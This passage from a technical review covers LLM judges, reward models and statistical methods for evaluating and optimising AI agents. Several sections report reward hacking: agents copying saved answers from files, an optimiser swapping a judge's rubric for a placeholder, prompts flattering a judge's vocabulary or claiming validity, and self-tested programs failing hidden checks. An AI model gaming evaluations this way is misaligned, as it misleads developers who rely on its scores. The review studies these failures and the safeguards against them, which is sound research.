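| GPT-5.5, researchers' program | +2.0 | −6.0 to +10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | −8.3 | −16.3 to −0.3 |

None of these effects is statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. The largest ones depend heavily on a few invoice agents that returned their answers in the wrong format, both with and without optimisation. Without the invoice task, every effect is within about seven points of zero.

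The intervals are too wide to rule out a benefit from self-optimisation. A true gain of 3.2 points, like the one in the step-by-step analysis, would not be detectable here. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports a similar but smaller result for a model that wrote control programs for robots. Letting the model test its drafts while writing also made no detectable difference to the programs' validation scores.

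### An outside check on each revision

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, then revised both the programs and their tests in each of ten rounds. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 on their own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation with slightly altered game dynamics. Some programs had never played well, while others had played well until a later revision ruined them.

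Stricter rules for the self-written tests didn't reliably help. In the game Breakout, final scores fell for four of six models when the agents could strengthen their tests but not weaken them, and for four of six when a program had to beat a trivial baseline. A hidden check that the agent could neither write nor read worked better. It compared each new program with the current one, returned only an accept or reject decision to the agent, and restored the old version if the new one was clearly worse. With this check, all six models did better in Breakout than with no protection.

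Much of the benefit may have come from restoring old versions. In a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of revisions, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep a revision, and 15.4 with the hidden check. In the main experiment, the hidden check had a larger advantage for most models. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 15.2 with the hidden check and 7.2 when its own tests decided. But the main experiment didn't equalise the number of revisions, and scores varied widely between runs.

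### Failures in a production system

The most detailed account of search going wrong in practice is Wahi's field study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. For several months in 2026, Wahi ran prompt-search loops for contract analysis, legal compliance review and the assessment of code quality. The study describes twelve failures in four classes:

| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Overrating tidy but dangerous code; ranking a typo above a serious violation; rejecting correct explanations that used other words; giving a score before the reasons |
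| Scoring code and metrics | Giving unreadable output a default score; crashing on correct answers in a new format; failing correct quotations for too little word overlap |
| Labels | Recording violations as compliant; including a case with an absurd expected answer |
| Reward hacking | Reading saved answers; copying the judge's favourite vocabulary; tuning a judge to a small sample |

Some of the judge's errors were serious. One program requested memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the service. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive.

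In one loop that tuned a code-quality judge to match reference scores from 1 to 5, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring code couldn't read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the placeholder. A constant 3 can have a lower error than a working judge even though it can't tell programs apart. For example, if the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.33, while a constant 3 has an error of 0.67. This loop was already comparing its output with reference answers, so replacing the judge's verdict with known labels would not have prevented the failure.

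Faulty labels did more lasting damage. Software that converted reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular string and recorded "no violation" when the string was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. In one case, the agent correctly flagged a contract that lacked legally required tax clauses. The judge followed the wrong label and marked the agent down, as any judge that agreed perfectly with the labels would have done. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised agreement with the labels but made the agent worse.

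Agents with file access also raised their scores by opening results saved from earlier evaluations and copying the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases this way, but 68.1% after Wahi deleted the saved results and removed the file tools. On each of six test suites, agents that could read the answers scored 100%, while agents that couldn't scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The true inflation may be slightly smaller than these differences, because some agents without the tools got stuck trying to use them.

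In only one of these dramatic cases did the search exploit a judge's mistake. In that case, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The original 23.1% was probably too low, since the judge also failed correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase. Even so, the increase doesn't show whether the agent became better at finding violations.

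A better judge would have prevented this last failure, but not the empty rubric, the deleted tax rules or the copied answers. Preventing those required stricter scoring code, correct labels and a test environment without the answers in it. The study is therefore good evidence that a search will exploit whatever raises its score, but weaker evidence about how often the judge causes such failures. Wahi recorded the failures as they came up, so their relative frequency is unknown.

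### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi also tried to fix the code-quality judge by rewriting its prompt, and measured how often the judge's scores matched the reference scores for 54 code directories. The match counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
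| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions to the judge barely helped. The only clear gain came from requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with the rubric's wording unchanged. A language model produces text in order, so reasons written after the score can only justify it. Wahi concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently.

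Three more matches than in round 1, or five more than in round 5, is weak evidence for that conclusion. Each round ran only once, with models from a single family. Most of the reference scores also came from another model. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories, and Wahi then tuned a model to within 0.3 points of their scores on average and used it to label the other 39. Asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying anyway.

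Results on a small tuning set can be misleading, as an earlier figure shows. The judge reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but if those were the 15 that the engineers had scored, the change from human to model-made labels may also have contributed.

### Safeguards

Wahi's redesigned system splits the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. A critic model diagnoses failures, an optimiser model drafts an edit, and an auditor model reviews the draft. None of these models has tools or can see the files. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved edits.

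Let M be 1 if an edit passes a set of mechanical checks, T be 1 if the auditor approves it, and R be the pass rate on the training cases. The system applies an edit only if M = 1 and T = 1, and keeps it only if

R(after) ≥ R(before).

Mechanical checks normally reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's required format. The format check would have stopped the empty rubric. The auditor can't overrule a rejection by these checks.

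The system also sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the models that write or review edits. If the training score rises while the held-out score doesn't, the system gives a warning. In the best example, with 100 cases, one round of optimisation raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this credible evidence of general improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases out of 19, and repeating an unchanged test often changed the result by one case. Most of the other suites had fewer than 20 cases, too few for a held-out set under the system's rules.

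Another safeguard is a test case that no honest agent can pass. Wahi found the first one by accident, when a faulty test case required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation. The agents that had copied the saved answers passed it, which exposed the copying. For the refund agent, a developer could add a request whose recorded answer is a refund of an arbitrary amount that no policy supports. An agent that issues exactly that refund has almost certainly seen the answers. Such a case can't detect an agent that flatters the judge without having seen the answers.

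In about fifty iterations, Wahi's system logged 13 rejections:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an unpassable case | 1 |

The six edits that lowered the pass rate had passed both the mechanical checks and the auditor. One of them cut a suite's score from 88.9% to 33.3%. An ordinary re-test caught these six, which make up nearly half of the log, but a re-test is only as reliable as the labels and judges it uses. In the contract suites with free-form answers, an LLM judge still determines the pass rate, so an edit that exploits that judge could satisfy the rule and be kept.

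The automatic checks also achieved less than the log suggests. Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder rubric. The two edits with too many examples came from an optimiser whose instructions allowed three, while the check allowed one. Wahi doesn't compare the system with a loop without the safeguards, so we can't tell from the study how much they improved the final agents. They do use little compute. In the run with 100 cases, the critic, optimiser and auditor used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

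### Reading what the search has learned

Search produces plain text, so a developer can look for tricks in a prompt before using it. Biddulph and Carroll tested this on three tasks with deliberately exploitable rewards. In one, the agent built a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase, then criticised its own answer. The judge was also given this criticism, so an agent could score higher by claiming that every link was valid.

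When a prompt made the agent cheat often, it usually spelled out the trick. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. When another model deleted the instructions to cheat from the prompts, cheating fell and the true reward rose, while the agent kept some of its legitimate gains.

However, the researchers explicitly asked for cheating in most runs, because the models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest it. They also told the deleting model which trick to remove, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The results therefore don't show how often an ordinary search finds such tricks, or how reliably a reviewer would spot an unfamiliar one. A few prompts produced cheating without describing it. The instruction to end every conversation by confirming the refund is readable, but a reviewer could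 easily mistake it for good customer service.

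## Fitting a judge to known outcomes and using it where outcomes are hidden

Developers often know the true outcomes of some past tasks even when they can't check new ones. For example, a retailer may have audited last year's kettle refunds but have no correct databases for the furniture refunds that its agent will handle next. Its developers could adjust a judge until its scores match the kettle outcomes, freeze it, and use its scores to improve the agent on furniture refunds. This works only if what the judge learned from kettle refunds also holds for furniture refunds and for the new versions of the agent that the optimiser produces.

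### Evolving a judge on clothing purchases

Teng and colleagues tested this idea in *JET*, mainly on WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The agent receives a request, browses the shop and buys something. The true reward, from 0 to 1, measures how well the purchase matches the request. The judge learned from clothing purchases and then guided a search on garden, beauty, electronics and grocery purchases, whose rewards stayed hidden.

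The judge is itself a program. It extracts evidence from the trajectory, asks a language model to assess it, adjusts the score with ordinary code, and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong. The experiment goes as follows:

1. An unimproved shopping agent attempts 500 clothing tasks for training, 300 for validation and 300 for a final check of the judge. The experimenters record the true rewards.
2. For 20 rounds, GPT-5.5 rewrites the judge's code to reduce its mean absolute error, which is the average gap between its scores and the true rewards. The error on the training tasks decides which version it rewrites next.
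3. The version with the lowest error on the validation tasks becomes the final judge, and its code stays fixed from then on.
4. For 40 rounds, GPT-5.5 rewrites the shopping agent's program with the help of the judge's scores and diagnoses. Every rewrite runs on the same 500 non-clothing tasks, and the search keeps it only if its average judge score beats the current best.
5. After the search, the experimenters read the true rewards of all the candidates. They also run the selected program on 500 new non-clothing tasks.

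The 20 rounds of rewriting cut the judge's error on the final-check clothing tasks from 0.148 to 0.117.

Teng and colleagues compared this judge with one that followed a fixed rubric, and with self-selection, in which the model that wrote the rewrites also scored them. They ran five complete searches per condition. Some began with the unimproved program (a cold start) and others with a program already optimised on clothing tasks (a warm start).

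| Start and judge | Reward before | Reward after search | Reward on new tasks | Exact success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, self-selection | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 24.8% |
| Cold, fixed rubric | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 37.2% |
| Cold, evolved judge | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 50.6% |
| Warm, no search | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 27.6% |
| Warm, fixed rubric | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 32.6% |
| Warm, evolved judge | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 34.2% |

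The evolved judge's gains carried over to new tasks. Its advantage over the fixed rubric from the cold start was 0.09 (95% interval roughly 0.03 to 0.15, based on the spread between searches). Its advantage from the warm start was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The judges' scores didn't overstate the true reward either. At the end of the cold-start searches, the evolved judge scored the selected programs at 0.75 on average, and their true reward was 0.78. The fixed rubric gave 0.57 when the true reward was 0.70. Only self-selection overstated the true reward, with a score of 0.78 when it was 0.61.

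### Selection regret and steering

The evolved judge could have produced better programs by choosing better among the candidates at the end or by leading the search to better candidates. To separate these effects, we can use selection regret, which is the true reward of the best candidate generated minus that of the candidate the judge selected.

In the cold-start searches, the fixed rubric's regret averaged only 0.0081. Its selected programs had a true reward of 0.6965, so perfect final selection would have raised this to 0.7046, still far below the evolved judge's 0.7797. The share of the gap that perfect selection would close is

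0.0081 / (0.7797 − 0.6965) = 9.7%.

The other 90% came from differences in the programs the searches generated. A judge can influence the search because its scores determine which program GPT-5.5 rewrites next, and because GPT-5.5 reads its scores and diagnoses. In one case, a customer wanted an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 ft 3 in by 6 ft, for under $130. The agent bought a rug in the right colours for $100, but it measured 2 ft by 8 ft, so the true reward was 0.833. The evolved judge also gave 0.833 and identified the size as the only error. The fixed rubric gave 0.32 and also flagged the price, which could lead GPT-5.5 to change something that already worked.

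Teng and colleagues also had both judges choose again from the candidates available at each round of the fixed-rubric searches. The evolved judge always picked the best program, while the fixed rubric would have picked a worse one in 17 of 40 rounds on average. The 9.7% covers only the final choice, so some of the steering may consist of avoiding bad choices during the search.

It is less certain that the written diagnoses helped. In a separate series of searches, programs reached 0.70 with diagnoses and 0.66 with scores alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

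In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that written feedback can transfer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to advise an agent during a task. In training, they paused the agent at a random step, had the adviser write 16 different pieces of advice, and let the agent finish the task separately with each. The adviser's reward was the agent's final success, so the adviser learned from true outcomes which advice helped.

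One adviser, trained only on questions that require several Wikipedia searches, also helped a larger agent with customer service. On the latest version of τ-bench, it raised the agent's success from 50.3% to 58.1% on 40 retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on 20 airline tasks. Agent-RRM, a reward model trained to imitate a teacher model's critiques and scores, cut airline success to 49.4% when it advised the same agent. But training on outcomes didn't guarantee transfer. A second adviser, trained on questions with the source passages attached, lowered the larger agent's success on a web-search test from 48.8% to 44.5%.

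### A judge without errors

Judge error and search failure both occur in WebShop, so they are hard to separate. Teng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on PushT, in which a program pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. The true outcome is the share of the goal that the block covers at the end. The hidden tasks start with the block further from the goal and use different physical damping.

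The judge's input included the final positions of the block and the goal. In the first round of the judge's evolution, GPT-5.5 wrote code that calculates their overlap exactly. This reduced the judge's error to zero, so a search using its scores was optimising the true outcome.

From a cold start with zero coverage, searches with this exact judge reached 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the fixed rubric and 0.63 for self-selection. Because the exact judge always selected the best available candidate, the remaining gap to full coverage comes from the search, which didn't generate better programs, or perhaps from the task, if full coverage isn't always achievable. The 0.15 difference between the exact judge and the fixed rubric is an estimate of the coverage lost to judge error.

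The published figures also allow the 9.7% calculation to be repeated for the other comparisons:

| Search | Gap between fixed rubric and evolved judge | Share closed by perfect final selection |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, cold start | 0.083 | 9.7% |
| WebShop, warm start | 0.036 | 55% |
| PushT, cold start | 0.148 | 21% |
| PushT, warm start | 0.065 | 73% |

Steering accounts for most of the gap only in the cold starts, perhaps because most of the program remains to be written. In the warm starts, where the program already works, picking the right candidate at the end accounts for more than half of the gap. The warm-start gap in WebShop is too small to be sure of, but final selection may still matter to a developer with a working agent.

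### Limits of the JET result

Much of what the judge learned in WebShop seems to have been the shop's scoring rule. When Teng and colleagues removed the language model from the finished judge and left only the code, its error on clothing stayed about the same, at 0.115. On the non-clothing trajectories, the code alone was more accurate than the full judge. This rule carries over from clothing to other products because WebShop scores both the same way. Teng and colleagues note that they did not test transfer to a different scoring rule, or to outcomes that depend on information the judge can't see.

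The size of the gain is also uncertain. All five searches in a condition appear to have used the same evolved judge, so they don't show how much the gain depends on luck in evolving that judge. In the separate series mentioned above, searches from the same starting program with an evolved judge reached only 0.70, and 0.69 on new tasks. The fixed rubric achieved about the same in the main experiment, but the separate series had no fixed-rubric condition to compare against directly.

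The same series shows that a judge can have low error on labelled trajectories and still guide a search poorly. The unevolved judge had a slightly lower error on clothing than the fixed rubric (0.148 against 0.158), yet searches guided by it ended at 0.28, no better than the unimproved program. Searches reached 0.55 with a judge whose prompt alone had been fitted to the labels, and 0.70 when GPT-5.5 could also rewrite the code.

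The evolved judge gave too much credit to complete failures. On 15 purchases that should have scored zero, it gave 0.40 on average, while the fixed rubric gave 0.15. This did little harm in WebShop because complete failures were rare there. Refunds mostly either succeed or fail, so a judge that gives failures generous partial credit would be a riskier optimisation target for refunds.

### Fitting the text of a rubric

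Quinn and colleagues fitted only a judge's rubric, to reduce false acceptance. Their method, RubricForge, applies the *GEPA* prompt search described earlier to the rubric, and shows the model that revises the rubric the true outcomes of the trajectories the judge got wrong. That model has to describe evidence visible in the trajectory, such as repeated "order not found" errors, so that the judge can apply the rubric without knowing the outcomes.

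The search used 85 labelled τ-bench trajectories to revise rubrics and 26 to choose the final one. Quinn and colleagues then froze that rubric and tested it on 62 other trajectories. A single 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge.

| Verdicts on the test trajectories | Generic rubric | Fitted rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted, of 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| Successes rejected, of 10 | 8 | 8 |

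The fitted rubric accepted a third fewer failures, although Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly half. It caught every failure that the generic rubric caught, plus three more. In one of those three, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. With only three disagreements, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.248).

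False rejections did not increase, but both judges rejected eight of the ten successes. With the fitted rubric, Youden's index is only 0.20 − 0.115 = 0.085, so the judge barely distinguished successes from failures. On WebShop, false acceptances fell from 23 to 22 of 47 failures. The fitted rubric also ranked purchases slightly better, but its scores were further from the true rewards.

Using labels as examples was worse than using them to revise the rubric. When Quinn and colleagues added four labelled trajectories to the generic prompt, the judge accepted 17 of the 52 failures. They didn't use any of the rubrics to optimise an agent, so the study doesn't show whether the lower false acceptance rate would hold under optimisation. Wahi's rewritten rubrics barely improved agreement with reference scores, which is another reason to expect only modest gains from fitting text alone.

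### Trained reward models on new tasks

Training the judge's weights on outcomes lets it learn more than a rubric can state. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on online shopping, household chores and simulated science experiments. They let an agent continue several times from each of many points in its runs, and trained the reward model to predict how well the agent did on average from each point.

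They then used it to choose the best of five attempts on those three kinds of task and on six new ones. The overall score rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5. An untrained judge of the same size reached only 52.1, so the gain came from the training and not merely from having more attempts. Scores rose on five of the six new tasks:

| New task | Single attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
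| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 52.1 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 43.9 |

BabyAI resembles the household tasks used in training, which may explain some of its large gain. The decline on planning puzzles shows that a reward model can help on average and still choose badly on a particular new task.

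*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a fitted judge as a reward for reinforcement learning instead of for selection. The judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, lists the conditions for success, and can send another model to inspect the live system. It learned from true outcomes on desktop tasks, and its weights then stayed fixed.

The training reward discouraged needless inspections. A correct verdict earned 1 point without an inspection and 0.7 with one, while a wrong verdict lost 0.7 without and 0.3 with. If the judge would be right with probability c without inspecting and d after inspecting, its expected rewards are 1.7c − 0.7 and d − 0.3. Inspection therefore pays only if

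d > 1.7c − 0.4.

A judge that is right 75% of the time without inspecting should inspect only if doing so would raise its accuracy above 87.5%. If it is already right 83% of the time, no inspection is worthwhile.

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with true outcomes by 8.3 percentage points on desktop tasks, to 82.0%. Agreement rose by 4.0 points on phone tasks and by only 1.3 points on web tasks, to 62.8%. Smaller judges gained much more on web tasks because they started lower, but they also ended at about 62%.

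When the trained judge supplied the reward, the share of 280 desktop tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. With the untrained judge, it rose to 45.7%. On 74 tasks that use several applications, which the agent hadn't trained on, the number solved rose from 13 to 17 with the trained judge and to 15 with the untrained one. These differences are small and come from one training run per judge. The judge's training set also had 280 desktop tasks, probably the same ones, so this experiment tests the judge on a changing agent more than on new tasks.

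It does provide a rare measurement of a fitted judge's accuracy during optimisation. Over the training run, the fitted judge's verdicts matched the true outcomes 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge. Its advantage was 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second. The fitted judge therefore remained more accurate than the untrained one as the agent changed, although its false acceptances could still have increased.

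### When transfer fails

A fitted judge can fail because the meaning of success has changed. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on coding tasks where success meant passing software tests. They then tested it on real work done with the coding agent OpenHands, where they measured success by whether the project accepted the change and by how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. The judge's AUROC was 0.48 for acceptance and 0.45 for survival, no better than guessing. Judges trained partly on real outcomes reached 0.64 to 0.69 in the best cases. A refund judge fitted under last year's policy would have a similar problem if the retailer changed its rules for furniture.

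A judge may also lack evidence it needs, and more labels can't supply it. Suppose the refund tool sometimes reports success without changing the database, for 3% of kettle refunds and 30% of furniture refunds. A judge fitted to kettle trajectories would rightly learn to trust the tool's report, and would then accept all the furniture failures. Wang, Lu and colleagues' judge fell from 82.0% agreement to 74.1% when it couldn't inspect the live system, even on the desktop tasks it had been trained for.

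A judge that was accurate for old agents can also be inaccurate for new ones. Li found that error rates measured on one agent failed to correct the scores of another. Xia and colleagues trained their reward model only on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model transferred well to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average score rose by 12.6 points. With a Qwen agent, the average rose by 7.2 points, but the score on tool queries fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

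Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar split with a judge trained on code survival. When the judge chose among four attempts at each SWE-bench issue, it beat random choice by 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5. It had probably learned features that correlated with success for some agents but not for Opus.

More detailed labels reduced this problem. Only about 4% of the real work had a known survival outcome, so Wang, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 label all of it for 24 behaviours, such as insufficient testing or misunderstanding the user. A judge trained to predict both the behaviours and survival beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. On 148 issues with both successful and failed attempts, it picked a success from eight attempts 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a judge trained without the behaviour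 labels and 57.9% for random choice.

This success depended heavily on the training setup. A version with the same behaviour labels that predicted the exact fraction of surviving code, instead of whether all of it survived, picked a success only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.62 across all the SWE-bench attempts, so comparing AUROCs would not have revealed this difference.

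The better judge was also a weak substitute for true outcomes in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on equal amounts of real work selected in different ways, then tested it on 500 issues. The model solved 233 issues before fine-tuning, 239 after training on work the judge selected, and 252 after training on work whose code had survived in full.

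## Spending a small supply of ground truth

Fitting a judge requires labels, which are runs or tasks whose true outcome someone has checked. A developer could instead use those labels to measure the current agent, decide when to stop optimising, or confirm the final result. A label that has guided optimisation is weaker evidence about the resulting agent, so it helps to decide in advance what each label is for.

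### Correcting many scores with a few labels

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 runs of the refund prompt whose mistakes looked convincing to it, and passes 71%. Someone then checks the databases for a random sample of 100 further runs. Of these, 59 are correct, but the judge passes 72 because it wrongly accepts 19 and wrongly rejects 6. Its pass rate on the checked runs is 13 points too high, so the developer subtracts 13 points from 71% and estimates a success rate of 58%.

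This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

(mean of J over the N unlabelled runs) − (mean of J − R over the n labelled runs),

with a 95% interval of

±1.96 √(Var(J − R)/n + Var(J)/N).

The interval is valid for large samples no matter how bad the judge is. But the labelled runs must be a random sample of the runs the developer wants to know about, and the judge must not have learned from them.

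A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

(mean of R, labelled) + λ × (mean of J, unlabelled − mean of J, labelled).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original method. In the refund example, the best λ is about 0.5.

| Method | Estimated success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
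| Judge alone, 2,000 runs | 71% | ±2.0 points |
| Labels alone, 100 runs | 59% | ±9.6 points |
| Both, λ = 1 | 58% | ±9.7 points |
| Both, λ = 0.5 | 58.5% | ±8.5 points |

The judge alone has by far the narrowest interval, and it is the only one that misses the true rate of 58%.

However many runs the judge scores, it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1/(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the true outcome across runs. At r = 0.7 the limit is 1.96, so 100 labels do the work of nearly 200. At r = 0.9 it is 5.3, and at r = 0.3 only 1.1. In the refund example r is 0.48, and 100 labels can never be worth more than about 129.

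Past a certain point, more judging is therefore wasted money. For the estimate with λ = 1, the cheapest mix of labelled and unlabelled runs satisfies

n/N = √(Var(J − R)/Var(J) × cost of a verdict/cost of a label).

If checking a database costs 500 times as much as a judge's verdict, the refund developer should have the judge score about 21 unlabelled runs for every labelled one.

### A judge no better than the agent

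Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a stricter limit for agents that are at least as good as their judge. Suppose verdicts and outcomes are pass or fail, and the labelled runs are a uniform random sample. If the judge agrees with the true outcome at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds, then r² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased estimate can save more than half the labels.

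The saving is often much smaller. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the judge is right on 80% of them. If all of the judge's errors are false rejections, r² is 0.375, and each label gives as much information as up to 1.6 labels would without the judge. If all of its errors are false acceptances, the judge passes everything, so its verdicts add no information even though it is still right on 80% of tasks.

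The theorem doesn't cover a judge that is better at judging than the agent is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two to four. Many agents still fail often enough for this exception to matter. It applies to the refund judge, which is right on 75% of the labelled runs while the agent is right on 59%, so the limit here comes from the judge's modest correlation.

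In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the limit calculated from r was below two in almost every case. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the limit came close to two for some models.

Comparing two agents is harder than measuring one because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, a correction to the judge's scores may suit one model better than the other. The developer therefore needs labels for both versions. In Li's paired comparisons, using a judge saved few labels.

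### Calibrating first and auditing later

*Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, uses labels in two steps. The first step fits a curve from judge scores to expected true outcomes, constrained so that a higher score never predicts a lower outcome. The second step labels a small sample from every new version and tests whether the curve's average error on that version is zero. If it isn't, the developer either fits a new curve or stops reporting success rates for that version.

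In a test on 4,961 chat prompts and five systems, the method ordered pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time with labels on 5% of the data, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Confidence intervals based on raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals covered it about 95% of the time. The audit also flagged a deliberately unhelpful system, which the curve had scored 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

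That system makes the ranking result look better than it is, since four of the ten possible pairs include it and should be easy to rank. The labels were also GPT-5's scores, so the 99% measures agreement with a gold judge. The audit is the part that carries over to agents, since it checks each new version instead of assuming that old labels still apply.

The calibration can also correct for response length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helped where length was irrelevant to quality but hurt where better answers were longer. On one set of ranked answers, the method found 58% of the true top two without the correction and 52% with it. Without labels, a developer can't tell which case applies.

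A developer who has fitted the judge to the labels can't simply reuse them to correct it, because the judge will look too accurate on them. One option is to use some labels for fitting and the rest for correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a less wasteful method, which trains several predictors on different subsets of the labels and corrects each one with the labels it wasn't trained on, so that every label is used for both purposes. This consistently gave more precise results than setting some labels aside for training.

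### The winner's curse

Labels become a less reliable measure of a prompt once the developer has used them to choose it, as in the earlier example of 20 equally good refund prompts tested on eight cases. Suppose 100 prompts each succeed on 60% of requests, and each is tested on 50 labelled cases. If the results are independent, the highest score will average about 77%. On 50 new cases, the prompt with that score would average 60%.

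The inflation shrinks slowly as the test grows. With 200 cases instead of 50, the best of the 100 prompts would still score about 69%.

Picking the winner is still worthwhile if the prompts really differ. If their true success rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner would score about 80% on 50 cases but have a true success rate of about 65%, so the developer would gain about five points, not the apparent twenty.

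### What each consultation reveals

Search makes the problem worse because each new candidate depends on earlier scores. If a changed prompt behaves differently on only one of 50 cases and the score rises by two points, the developer learns the right behaviour for that case. Over many rounds, this information accumulates in the prompt, even if nobody looks at the cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading a held-out score can be when the held-out data was also used to choose features. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these scored over 63% on the held-out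 set.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out set. When a candidate's training and held-out scores are close, the program returns the training score. When they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out set except when a candidate has overfitted. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

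The formal guarantee is of little use to a refund team. The theorem requires about 1.2 million held-out cases for 40 queries, with an error of at most ten percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one overfitted candidate. The theorem covers the worst case, and Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Their practical version sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference. If a new refund prompt changes the outcome of 10 out of 50 cases, it would need a net gain of at least four cases to count.

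They tested the rule with an attack that anyone could run. The attacker submits random answers, keeps those that score better than a coin flip, and combines them by majority vote. With exact scores on 4,000 hidden labels, the combined entry scored far better than chance on those labels but no better than chance on other data. When the Ladder reported the scores instead, they were only slightly biased. On 1,785 submissions to a real competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as exact scores, although there had been little overfitting to prevent.

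Agents seem to need even less feedback than this. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. Learning only whether each new model beat the best so far worked as well as seeing exact scores, or better. Their bound on the gap between measured and true performance at the j-th improvement in T rounds is

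√(ln(2C/δ)/(2n)),

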